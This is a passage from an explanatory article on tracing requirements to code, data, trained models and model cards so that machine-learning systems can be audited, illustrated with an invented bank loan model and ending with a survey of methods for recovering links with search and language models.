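# Traceability from requirements to source code and model documentation for auditing machine-learning systems

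## Requirements, trace links, model cards and audits

Requirements traceability is the practice of maintaining links between what a system must do and what its developers produce, such as designs, code, tests and documents. Software engineers have practised it for decades, especially in fields like aviation and medical devices, where somebody has to check a product before people depend on it. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so the links must also cover datasets, training runs and trained models. The links matter most when a developer makes a public claim, for instance that a model treats older and younger customers alike, and an auditor wants to know what evidence supports it.

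### Requirements and quality dimensions

A requirement is a condition that the system must satisfy, stated so that someone can check it. "The model should be fair" is not a requirement, because two people could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is fair without either making a mistake. Fairness is a quality dimension, a general property that the system should have, like accuracy, robustness or privacy, and requirements specify what that property means for the system.

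Take an invented example. A bank trains a model to predict which loan applicants will default, and it refuses applicants whose predicted risk is too high. Requirement 12 in the bank's specification reads: the rate of wrongly refused applicants over 60 must be within 3 percentage points of the rate for everyone else. "Wrongly refused" means that the applicant would have repaid. For each age group, the rate is

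$$W = \frac{\text{refused applicants who would have repaid}}{\text{all applicants who would have repaid}}$$

and the model meets the requirement if $|W_{\text{over 60}} - W_{\text{others}}| \le 3$ percentage points.

ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO, 2023) gives developers a list of quality dimensions for AI systems, extending an older model for ordinary software. It defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps that up in any circumstances, including when its inputs are biased, hostile or invalid. Transparency is the degree to which the relevant people get appropriate information about the system. The standard lists fairness and privacy in a note under "societal and ethical risk mitigation", alongside accountability and respect for the rule of law, and doesn't give them separate entries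 among its additions for AI.

ISO also changed the entry on functional correctness, because machine-learning systems usually make some errors. Requirement 12 therefore limits the error rate, so one wrongly refused pensioner does not breach it.

A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation. Voting on the draft, which the European standards committee circulated as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, closed in March 2026. By September, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, listed it as a final draft. The new edition sorts product quality into nine characteristics, from functional suitability to safety. It also adds traceability as a quality of AI services, meaning the degree to which one can trace what the service delivers to or from its users' needs.

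*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes the standard as high-level, so anyone who applies it in industry must still define metrics and thresholds. At the bank, someone had to choose the figures of 3 percentage points and 60.

### Artifacts and trace links

An artifact is anything that developers produce, such as a requirement, dataset, script, trained model, test result or document. A trace link is a recorded relation between two artifacts, such as "this function implements requirement 12". *Enhancing Requirements Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) describes the link as going from a source artifact, here the requirement, to a target artifact that depends on it. A useful link also records the kind of relation, because an auditor needs to distinguish a function that implements a requirement from a test that verifies it.

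Research on trace links has mostly concerned ordinary software. *SoK* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 studies of how to recover such links and identifies 22 types of artifact and 23 types of association between them. Source code appears in 68% of the studies and requirements in 41%, and the link between the two is the most studied, with 25 papers. Only one paper covers links from regulations to requirements, which might matter a good deal to an auditor. The associations join artifacts such as requirements, designs, code, tests and bug reports, but none involves a dataset or a trained model. The "models" in the review are abstract descriptions of a program's design. The review may have missed some work on data, because its search terms did not include "dataset" and it covered only software-engineering journals and conferences. Still, a machine-learning team that takes a ready-made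 scheme from this literature will have to add datasets and trained models to it.

Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) gave the standard definition of requirements traceability in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*. They defined it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to the system in use, including every later round of revision. They arrived at this definition after a year of focus groups, questionnaires and observation with more than 100 practitioners, who disagreed on what the word meant. Some defined traceability by its purpose, and others by the mechanism, the information to link, or the direction of tracing.

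Forward tracing starts at a requirement and follows it to the code, tests and documents that came out of it. It exposes requirements that nobody implemented or tested. Backward tracing starts with a piece of code or a sentence in a document and looks for the requirement behind it. According to PPI's *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, this guards against "gold plating", meaning design elements, code or tests that no requirement calls for. In the bank's case, a backward trace might turn up a line that feeds applicants' postcodes into the model although nobody asked for it.

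Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguished the period before a requirement enters the written specification from the period after. The earlier period includes the people who wanted the requirement, the arguments they had and the versions they dropped, while the later one includes design, code and tests. Existing tools mainly served the later period, but the researchers attributed most of the practitioners' problems to poor records of the earlier one. The records were poor partly for social reasons. The people who could record where a requirement came from saw the job as optional and gained little from it, and the people who needed the record later could not say in advance what they would want to know.

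### What changes with machine learning

Gotel and Finkelstein argued that traceability problems after the specification would disappear if a formal method turned the specification automatically into a running program and repeated the steps after each change. In machine learning, the team instead writes a training script that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in a dataset. Nobody derives the weights from the specification, and nobody can point to the part of them that carries out a given requirement, whereas a programmer can often point to the function that does.

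The behaviour that the requirement limits depends on the data, the training code, the settings (how long to train, or how high a risk the bank will accept) and the resulting weights. A change in any of them can alter the two refusal rates. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that because a model's behaviour depends on data and parameters, government buyers cannot easily specify it in advance and have to keep monitoring it in use. ISO notes that AI systems do not always give the same output for the same input, and that their behaviour can change over time. A test result therefore describes one particular model on one particular dataset, and is much less useful if it is not linked to both.

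*Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* cites a 2015 Google paper by Sculley and colleagues, which pointed out that only a small fraction of a real machine-learning system is machine-learning code. The rest is infrastructure, which can matter a lot to a requirement. At the bank, a short script that fills in missing birth dates may determine who counts as over 60, and it may be several steps away from any machine-learning code.

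### Model cards, system cards and audits

Most outsiders see none of this, but they may see a model card, a short public document in which a developer describes its own trained model's intended use, data, test results and limits. The original proposal gave the model card nine sections. A system card is a longer document of the same kind, in which the developer also describes the product and safeguards around the model. The bank's model card would describe the default predictor, and its system card would add the online application form, the staff who review refusals and the procedure for appeals.

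An audit checks a system or its records against stated criteria, which could include requirement 12. Auditors may belong to the organization or come from outside it.

The purpose of an audit is usually accountability, which has a more exact meaning than "openness". In *FunnelAudit*, a method for auditing recommender systems, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as a relation between an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge that conduct. The relation also needs an object, a standard and defined authority for the forum. At the bank, the actor is the team that built the model, the object is the model's treatment of older applicants, and the standard is requirement 12. The forum might be the bank's internal audit department, or a regulator where the law gives it that power. Without a forum, readers can learn from a model card,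 but none of them can demand an answer.

### Requirement 12, link by link

Suppose that the bank has kept the following links for its loan model. All the details are invented.

| Artifact | What it holds | Its link |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, version 7 | Past loans, with each borrower's age and whether they repaid | Supplies the training and test data for requirement 12 |
| Training script | Code that fits the model and gives extra weight to errors on borrowers over 60 | Implements requirement 12 |
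| Evaluation script | Code that counts wrong refusals in each age group | Verifies requirement 12 |
| Result | 11.2% for people over 60, 9.1% for everyone else | Comes from the evaluation script |
| Model card sentence | "Wrong refusals are 2.1 percentage points more common among applicants over 60." | Reports the result |

An auditor who starts with the model card can ask which result supports the sentence. If the bank kept no link between the two, the 2.1 figure might come from last year's model, and readers of the card could not tell.

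The auditor also needs to know which trained model the team tested and whether it is the one now used for loan decisions. A team that tried five models could report the best one's results and deploy another, perhaps by accident, and the two percentages alone would not show this. The auditor will also want the counts. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 borrowers over 60 who repaid and 9,000 others who repaid, and the model would have refused 112 and 819 of them. The gap is 2.1 points, which is inside the limit. But with so few older borrowers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 4.1 points, so the test cannot rule out a breach. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* raises the same objection to an earlier method, which checked only whether a success rate reached a threshold and not how much confidence the observed rate deserved. Requirement 12 does not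 specify how much confidence is needed either, and the auditor could reasonably send it back for rewording.

The auditor can use the link to the evaluation script to check that the code computes the rate named in the requirement, which the percentages alone cannot show. Suppose that four in five borrowers repaid in each age group, and that the script divides the number of wrong refusals by all borrowers instead of by those who repaid. Every rate is then a fifth too low, and a real gap of 3.5 points is reported as 2.8, which is under the limit.

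By following the dataset link, the auditor finds that version 7 contains only people to whom the bank gave a loan, since the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The 11.2% and 9.1% therefore describe past borrowers, although the requirement and the model card both refer to applicants. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 calls this problem selection bias, which arises when the way people collect a sample makes it unrepresentative of the real world. Without the link, the auditor might never learn which people the percentages describe.

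Requirement 12 is also linked to the lines of the training script that give extra weight to errors on older borrowers. If no such link exists, the auditor can ask whether any part of training serves the requirement. If none does, the gap of 2.1 points may be luck, and the next round of training could push it past 3. A correct link shows that somebody wrote those lines to meet requirement 12, but not that the lines had any effect on the gap.

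The auditor may also ask why the bank chose 3 points and 60. The bank made that decision before the specification was written, in the period where Gotel and Finkelstein found most of the problems. If the bank kept no record of it, the auditor can confirm that the bank met its own limit but has little basis for judging whether the limit was sensible.

A gap in the traceability chain means either that nobody did the work or that somebody did it and left no record. The auditor has to ask people to find out which.

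There are five main views on how to make trace links. The first is that developers should record them while they build the system. The second is that software should recover missing links afterwards, using search and language models. The third is that the training pipeline should log the data, code and settings it used. The fourth is that each statement in a model card should be tied to the code and tests behind it. The fifth is that developers should use an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from each requirement to the evidence for it. Supporters of these views disagree about whether anyone can trace a requirement into a trained model, whether links stay correct as the system changes, and whether they help auditors hold a developer to account.

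## Recording links while the system is built

Engineers who build software for aircraft and medical devices usually want developers to record trace links as they work, because whoever writes a piece of code knows why it exists. A year later that person may have forgotten or left, and somebody else has to work out the reason from code that could often have been written for several reasons. Suppose the bank's training script multiplies some errors by 1.5. The programmer may have added that line to meet requirement 12 or to make up for a shortage of older borrowers in the data, and an auditor can't tell which from the script.

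Missing links can cause trouble long before an audit. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a project in which researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology worked with a large telecommunications company that had quality problems. Missing links between requirements and tests hindered a solution.

In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings of a research meeting, Niu and colleagues argue that links recovered after a system is built can help people estimate what a change would affect, but do little to help a programmer make the change.

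### Comments, schemas and the trace matrix

The simplest method is a comment. Each requirement gets a unique number, and the programmer writes "implements requirement 12" above the function that does so. Searching the code for that phrase then finds every such function. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as mostly manual work, since engineers look up the code and the requirement and type the comment themselves. Nothing checks what they type. If a programmer writes 21 instead of 12, or if the bank later drops requirement 12, the program runs as before and the comment remains unchanged.

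Comments also leave each programmer to decide what to link. Many teams therefore first agree on a schema, called a traceability information model, that lists which types of artifact must be linked to each other. The schema in *SWE-052*, a page of NASA's software handbook, varies with the class of software. Projects in Classes A to C, which include spaceflight software, must link software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design components, tests and known faults, and must link design components to code. Class D projects need only link requirements to hazards, tests and faults. A machine-learning team might also require a link from every reported result to one trained model and one version of the test data.

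A trace matrix is a table that links requirements to artifacts, with a row for each requirement and a column for each type of artifact. NASA advises projects to start the matrix at the beginning, list each requirement only once and make a team member responsible for the table. The team fills in the columns from left to right as it produces the design, code and tests. Reading a row from left to right traces a requirement forward to these artifacts, and reading left from a function traces it back to its requirement. A cell can have several entries if a requirement needs several functions, and a function can appear in several rows if it serves more than one requirement.

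Here is an invented matrix for ten of the bank's requirements.

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Reject forms with no income | `check_income` | Test 1 |
| 12. Keep the gap in wrong refusals within 3 points | `weight_errors` | Test 2 |
| 13. Fill in missing birth dates from customer records | `fill_birth_date` | Test 3 |
| 14. Send borderline cases to staff | `route_to_staff` | Test 4 |
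| 15. Give each refused applicant a reason | `write_reason` | Test 5 |
| 16. Log every decision | `log_decision` | |
| 17. Delete applications after six years | `delete_old` | |
| 18. Encrypt stored incomes | `encrypt_income` | |
| 19. Reach a decision within five seconds | | Test 6 |
| 20. Let applicants appeal online | | |

The program also contains a ninth function, `add_postcode`, which appears in no row.

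A coverage check counts the links in both directions:

$$\text{implementation coverage} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\%, \qquad \text{test coverage} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%, \qquad \text{functions with a requirement} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 89\%$$

A manager can't tell from the percentages how many requirements have both code and a test. With counts of eight and six out of ten, the number with both could be anywhere from four to six, and here it is five.

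Requirements 16, 17 and 18 have code but no test, so the bank has no evidence that those functions work. The gap for requirement 17 is probably the most worrying, because if the deletion function fails, old applications stay on the server and nobody may notice for years. Requirement 20 has neither code nor a test, which suggests the team forgot about online appeals or put them off.

Requirement 19 is linked to a test but not to any code. An applicant's waiting time depends on nearly every function in the program, so the empty code cell may be correct. The bank should write that reason in the cell, because an auditor will otherwise take the blank for an omission.

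The remaining function, `add_postcode`, has no requirement. NASA calls such an element an "orphan" and tells the project team and its assurance staff to discuss whether the software needs it. If it does, they add the missing requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl mention the worse possibility that the code introduces behaviour nobody wanted. A postcode can reveal a lot about an applicant's ethnicity or age, so this function might matter more than all the empty cells together.

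A filled cell shows only that someone made a link. Test coverage would still be 60% even if Test 2 were the faulty evaluation script that divides wrong refusals by all borrowers.

### What DO-178C requires of ordinary software

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation regulators recognize for aircraft software. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, the first version dates from 1982. A joint American and European committee finished the current version in 2011, and regulators recognized it in 2013. Developers assign software to a level based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. *DesCert* (2022) lists the five levels as catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no effect (E). The objectives are strictest for Level A, and none apply to Level E.

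Developers start from requirements for the whole aircraft system and work down to code. For example, an aircraft might be required to warn its crew when fuel is low. The developers turn the software's part of this requirement into high-level requirements, such as "switch on the warning light within 5 seconds of fuel falling below 600 kg". They then break each of these into low-level requirements, which the standard requires to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code "without further information". One might read: "Take a reading from the fuel sensor every second. After three readings in a row below 600 kg, set the warning output to 1." The programmer writes a function that does this. A tester feeds it three readings of 590 and checks that the light comes on, then two readings of 590 and one of 610 and checks that the light stays off.

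The developers must link system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level requirements to low-level requirements, and low-level requirements to source code. Each link must work in both directions. They must also link the tests to the requirements. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists this "trace data" among the products of a DO-178C project, along with the design description and the source code. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, so developers of Level D software don't have to trace source code to them.

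The backward links matter because they expose code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the programmer adds a line to ignore readings below zero, because broken sensors sometimes produce them. A reviewer who traces the line backwards finds no low-level requirement for it, so the team has to discuss it. They may then realize that a sensor stuck at a negative value would leave the crew with no warning.

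DO-178C also includes a check that works even if the programmer recorded a false link. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes this measurement, called structural coverage analysis. In the fuel example, no requirement mentions negative readings, so no test is likely to include one, and the analysis would show that the extra line never ran. This would mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the line shouldn't be there.

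Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies heavily on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirements set the fuel warning at 600 kg and that is too little to reach an airport, the warning will come too late even if every link is correct. DO-178C also assumes that a person wrote the code from low-level requirements, but a model's weights are learned in training.

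### ReqToCode

A trace matrix and the code are separate files, so a programmer can delete a function without updating the matrix. In *ReqToCode*, Schlathölter (2026) proposes making each requirement part of the code, so that a broken link stops the program from building.

The method uses a tool that regularly reads the requirements from wherever the team manages them and generates a small piece of code for each one. Schlathölter calls this piece of code a Traceable. In Java, it is a named constant that contains the requirement's number and status. Developers review the generated constants and add them to the codebase like any other change. A programmer who implements requirement 12 then attaches its constant to the function, and a tester attaches the same constant to the test.

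The compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, already checks that every name in the code exists, so it checks the links too. A programmer who types 21 instead of 12 gets an error only if there is no requirement 21. When the team drops a requirement, the tool first marks its constant as deprecated, and programmers see a warning wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period the tool deletes the constant, and the program will not compile until someone has removed or replaced each reference.

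A changed requirement is harder to catch. If the bank tightens the limit in requirement 12 from 3 points to 2, the constant still exists and everything compiles. Schlathölter handles this by comparing dates. In the paper's example, someone edits a requirement on 18 February, but its code last changed on 29 January, so the tool flags the pair for review. Since the links are part of the code, the tool can also compute a coverage report for any past version, so an auditor would not have to rely on a matrix that the team filled in the week before the audit.

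Schlathölter tests the idea only on an invented car component that checks sensor readings and on Ariadne, a working version that traces its own requirements. The paper has no measurements and no comparison with a team that used comments or a matrix, so it's unclear how many bad links the method prevents or how much work it adds.

The compiler can confirm that a link points to a real requirement, but not that the code meets the requirement. It also cannot detect a missing link. Schlathölter acknowledges both limits, but also writes that code without a reference to a valid Traceable will fail to build. By the paper's own account, that is true only of code with an invalid reference. The bank's `add_postcode` has no reference and would compile without a warning, although a coverage report that started from the functions could find it.

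Ariadne is also harder to use for machine learning because it generates code for Java, C and C++, whereas most training scripts are in Python, which normally looks up names only when a program runs. Schlathölter notes that such languages may need extra tools to give the same guarantee.

### Do links help engineers?

In a controlled experiment, Mäder and Egyed (2015, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*) gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing programs, with trace links for half of the tasks. The participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on whether they understood the problem rather than on their programming skill.

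Antony describes the experiment in more detail in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, an article for the software company itemis. Mäder and Egyed drew four tasks from bug reports for GanttProject, a project-scheduling program, and four from changes to the specification for iTrust, a program that manages medical records. For tasks with links, participants saw the links listed in a separate window, and clicking one opened the right file with the relevant code highlighted. Participants completed 461 tasks in all.

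| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

Participants with links were therefore 24% faster. The 50% increase in correct solutions reported in the paper's abstract is relative and corresponds to a rise of 24 percentage points.

The researchers decided which tasks came with links, so the difference was probably caused by the links and not by better engineers keeping better records. But the participants had not written either program, and a programmer who already knows the code would presumably gain less. Auditors are also new to the code, which makes the result somewhat encouraging for audits, although checking a claim is a different task from fixing a bug. The researchers supplied the links, so the times leave out the work of recording them. Some participants found the links confusing and asked for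 explanatory comments, which suggests that developers should record why a link exists as well as what it joins.

The experiment cannot show whether teams that keep good links produce software with fewer defects. Rempel and Mäder (2017) studied this question in 24 open-source projects. According to Mäder's summary in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, they measured how complete the links were for each software component and compared this with the component's defects. For three of the four link-using development activities they considered, more complete links were associated with a lower defect rate.

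Rempel and Mäder concluded that complete links reduce defects. That may be right, but their study was observational, and a careful team is likely both to record more links and to make fewer mistakes. Careful teams may also report more of the defects they find, which would hide some of the benefit. The study found fewer defects in real projects with more complete links, while the experiment could only test short tasks. Given the experiment's result, I expect some of the relationship to be causal.

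*The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a review of earlier research, lists other benefits of traceability, such as helping engineers understand a system, check that it complies with rules and work out what a change will affect. The evidence for these benefits varies. One of the review's examples for the effects of changes is a paper proposing a tracing method that could assist developers, which is weaker support than a trial with 71 people.

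### Cost, neglect and links with a purpose

The main objection to recording links during development is that it takes time and people don't do it. Schlathölter cites a study of 55 practitioners by Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in which 80% named cost as the main barrier. NASA, which requires the links, warns that maintaining them can be labour-intensive.

Participants in the experiment saved 211 seconds per task. For a rough estimate, suppose the bank has 1,000 links, and each takes one minute to record and another to keep up to date. Programmers would then have to complete about 570 maintenance tasks before the links saved as much time as they took. This estimate leaves out the extra correct solutions, which could easily matter more than the time saved, since a single wrong fix to the loan model might affect thousands of applicants.

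The people who record trace links are often not the ones who benefit from them. Participants at the meeting that Antoniol and colleagues describe contrasted trace links, which may not be useful until certification, with the tickets that programmers use to manage their tasks, which are useful as soon as they are closed. Gotel and Finkelstein found much the same problem in 1994 with records of where requirements came from.

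Links can be poor even when a regulator requires them. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of the trace records that medical-device makers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval. All of the makers had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links at such uneven levels of detail that their purpose was hard to see. Rempel attributes such problems to a lack of planning, as projects often add links as an afterthought. This supports the safety engineers' view that developers should record links early, but it also shows how often developers fail to do so even under strict rules. Links that were correct at first can also become outdated.

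Software can do some of the clerical work of recording links. In *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (2020), a team used one tool to link requirements to designs and tests, and generated reports that supplied part of the trace data DO-178C requires. People still had to decide which artifacts to link.

Supporters of early recording also reply that a team doesn't need to link everything. Antoniol and colleagues list "purposed" and "cost-effective" among the field's long-standing goals, meaning that links should serve a definite need and be worth the effort. Rempel turns this into a procedure. The team writes down its goals and the activities that serve them, works out which of those activities need links, and records only the types of link they need. It then checks the recorded links against this plan for any that are missing, unsuitable or wrong. Rempel also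 built a prototype that can repeat this check whenever somebody changes an artifact. DO-178C and NASA's schema already apply a similar principle by requiring fewer links for less critical software.

If the bank records links only so that an auditor can check its claim about older applicants, it needs those for requirements 12 and 13. It needs the links for requirement 13 because the birth dates that `fill_birth_date` supplies determine who counts as over 60. That is 4 of the 14 links in the matrix, plus a few to the test data, the trained model, the result and the model card. This seems a reasonable amount of work for a claim that the bank makes in public.

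However, if most functions have no link, a function without one no longer stands out, and the auditor may never ask about `add_postcode`. The bank also has to know in advance what it will use the links for, and Gotel and Finkelstein found that people who later needed a record often couldn't say beforehand what they would want from it. A sensible compromise might be to require a link for every function that changes the model's input, whatever the link's purpose, and to follow the plan for the rest of the program.

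## Recovering missing links with search and language models

Few teams keep trace links as carefully as DO-178C requires. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, write that developers rarely establish links in advance. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, describe the links in industrial projects as frequently missing, incomplete or outdated, and code that AI agents write typically comes without any. To audit such a project, somebody has to reconstruct the links afterwards, which by hand means comparing every requirement with every file. In link recovery, software makes this comparison and proposes likely links for people to check.

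Recovery can be useful even if the developers recorded their links. According to *Automating Requirements Traceability* (2018), people who verify safety-critical systems often recover links from scratch without using the recorded ones, then compare the two sets. If the recovery software linked requirement 12 to `fill_birth_date` but the bank's matrix did not, the auditor could ask why. Schlathölter objects that recovery comes too late, but this matters less to an auditor, who also arrives after the code exists.

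### Precision, recall and F2

Researchers test recovery methods on finished programs whose true links are already known. Banerjee and colleagues used three of these benchmarks, all written in Java.

| Benchmark | Subject | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | True links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | Tourism | 58 | 116 | 6,728 | 308 (4.6%) |
| iTrust | Medical records | 131 | 226 | 29,606 | 286 (1.0%) |
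| Dronology | Drone flights | 57 | 184 | 10,488 | 393 (3.7%) |

Since true links make up only 1% to 5% of the possible pairs, a method that proposed no links at all would be right about at least 95% of them. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of proposed links that are true, and recall, the share of true links that the method proposes:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

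Here $TP$ is the number of true links that the method proposes, $FP$ the number of false links it proposes and $FN$ the number of true links it misses. For example, one method proposed 1,141 links for eTour, of which 269 were true, and missed 39 other true links. Its precision was 269/1,141 = 23.6% and its recall was 269/308 = 87.3%.

To rank methods by a single number, researchers often use F2, which gives recall more weight than precision:

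$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

In the example, F2 is 56.7%, while F1, which weights precision and recall equally and equals $2PR/(P+R)$, is 37%. F2 gives recall more weight because an auditor can usually reject a false link after looking at one file, but may have to search the whole program to find a missed one.

### Methods before 2025

Researchers have worked on link recovery since the 1990s. Early methods used each requirement as a query to search the code files.

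The simplest of these methods turns each text into a list of word weights. A word gets more weight if it appears often in the text and in few files overall:

$$w_{t,d} = n_{t,d} \, \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_t}$$

where $n_{t,d}$ is the number of times word $t$ appears in text $d$, $N$ is the number of files and $N_t$ is the number of files that contain the word. The similarity between requirement $r$ and file $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of weights:

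$$\cos(r,c) = \frac{\sum_t w_{t,r}\, w_{t,c}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,c}^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

Suppose the bank's program has 100 files, each with one function. A word that appears in one file gets a weight of 2, and one that appears in ten files gets a weight of 1. The table compares requirement 13, "Fill in missing birth dates from customer records", with two functions, ignoring word endings and small words like "in".

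| Word | Requirement 13 | `fill_birth_date` | `delete_old` |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill | 2 | 2 | |
| missing | 2 | | |
| birth | 2 | 2 | |
| date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| customer | 1 | 1 | |
| record | 1 | | 1 |
| delete | | | 2 |
| old | | | 2 |

The cosine is $10/(\sqrt{15}\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.82$ for `fill_birth_date` and $2/(\sqrt{15}\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.16$ for `delete_old`, so the right function ranks first. This method would work much less well for requirement 12, "Keep the gap in wrong refusals within 3 points", which may share no words with `weight_errors`, making the cosine 0.

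Latent semantic indexing can match texts that share no words. It starts with a table $A$ of the weights of every word in every file, and approximates it using a much smaller number of dimensions, $k$:

$$A \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

Each row of $U_k$ gives a word's position in the smaller space, and each row of $V_k$ gives a file's position. Words that often appear in the same files are close together. If "refusal" and "error" both often appear alongside "applicant", requirement 12 and `weight_errors` will probably have a cosine above 0.

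Later methods took word meanings from neural networks trained on large amounts of text. One of these, FTLR, compares each sentence of a requirement with each function in the code. Hey and Frattini ran all three methods on two benchmarks. On eTour, F2 was 44.8% for word weights, 45.3% for latent semantic indexing and 57.6% for FTLR. On iTrust, it was 22.3%, 25.4% and 24.0%, respectively. These scores are higher than an auditor should expect, because the researchers used the known correct links to choose how similar two texts had to be to count as linked, and an auditor doesn't have those links.

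Other researchers trained neural networks on known links. *Who's Who?* (Fuchss, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions T-BERT, an early language model that matched code changes to the bug reports and requests behind them better than word weights did. But training needs true links from the same project, and some projects never recorded any. A classifier for the same kind of link in *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) illustrates the problem. Two of its accuracy scores fell to 0.25 and 0.11 on code changes that had no known link, the case that matters for recovery.

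### Search followed by a language model

A general-purpose language model needs no existing links from the project, because its general training lets it assess whether a requirement and a file are related. LiSSA, a system that researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented in 2025, works in two steps. First, a neural network turns each requirement and each file into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and LiSSA selects the 20 files whose embeddings are closest to the requirement's. Second, LiSSA gives a language model the requirement and one file at a time, and prompts it for its reasoning and a yes-or-no answer on whether the two are linked.

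With the language model GPT-4o, LiSSA's F2 was 63.3% on eTour and 36.0% on iTrust, well above the older methods. But the language model can't approve a file that the search didn't select. Banerjee and colleagues found that the 20 selected files included 80.5% of the true links on eTour, 53.1% on iTrust and 44.8% on Dronology, so LiSSA's average recall could not have exceeded 59.5% with any language model. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, average precision rose from 27.8% to 43.6%, but recall fell from 51.0% to 42.3% because GPT-5 rejected more of the candidates.

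Search-based methods can miss relevant files, as they do for UC53, one of eTour's use cases (descriptions of how someone uses the program). In UC53, a tourist submits feedback about a site. The program checks that the tourist hasn't already done so, validates the form, stores the feedback and adds the site to a list of places visited. Six files implement this, but search-based methods find only the two whose wording is close to the use case. The other four use different terms, and although the code connects them to the first two, a method that judges each file separately ignores such connections.

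Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, keep the search but also use the connections between files, such as calls from one to another. Their method scores a whole set of files $S$ for each requirement:

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{c \in S} u(c) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{|S|}} \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} K_{ij}$$

where $u(c)$ is the relevance of file $c$ to the requirement and $K_{ij}$ measures how closely files $i$ and $j$ are connected. The method fixes the total number of links that people will have to review, and divides this number among the requirements so that the total score is as high as possible. A requirement that needs six files can therefore get six places while a simpler one gets two. Across 13 projects, this raised F1 by 6% in relative terms over the same search without the later steps, with gains on 12 of the projects. This is a modest improvement, but the fixed total would suit an auditor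 with a week to spend.

In *R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks each requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and each piece of code into its purpose, control flow, effects on variables and return values. It then scores how well the four pairs match, in both directions. For requirement 12, it would compare the condition "over 60" with the code's effects on a variable called `age`. Next, the model explains the proposed link, and a second call checks the explanation against the requirement and adjusts the score. R2Code also retrieves more code for complicated requirements than for simple ones.

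R2Code averaged an F1 of 73.1% on five Java and C# benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method. On iTrust, it used 42% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) than a standard search-and-judge system. Each correct link cost about $0.35, based on the paper's reported recall of 70.5%, or about 815 of the 1,156 true links in the paper's version of iTrust. The paper reports a cost of $0.25 per correct link, which assumes that R2Code found all 1,156.

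These scores are much higher than LiSSA's, but they come from a different version of the benchmark. R2Code's version of iTrust has 1,818 pieces of code and 1,156 true links, while the one Banerjee and colleagues used has 226 files and 286 true links. Even a plain keyword search has an F1 of 61.6% on R2Code's version, while Hey and Frattini's word weights got 21.7% on the other. Chen and colleagues call for researchers in this field to agree on how to measure performance, and researchers would evidently need to agree on the benchmarks too.

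Recovery works better when the two artifacts use similar language. Fuchss and colleagues link architecture documents to code by using a language model to extract the names of the program's components. The method's F1 score is 0.86, probably because architects and programmers tend to use the same names. *TVR* (2025) describes a search for missing links between automotive requirements. Filtering cut the possible pairs to 1,919, the language model proposed 502 links, and people judged 85.5% of them correct. That figure measures precision and doesn't show how many links the method missed.

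An auditor may also need links from requirements to tests or regulations. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) studied both in *TraceLLM*, along with links to designs but not to code. They tried different prompts on one part of the data and kept 40% of it for the final test, whereas an earlier study reported results on the same data used to write its prompt. Across eight language models and four datasets, their F2 scores were higher than those of earlier methods. The examples in the prompt affected the results, and a varied selection that took account of which examples were true links worked especially well.

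### Reading the whole program

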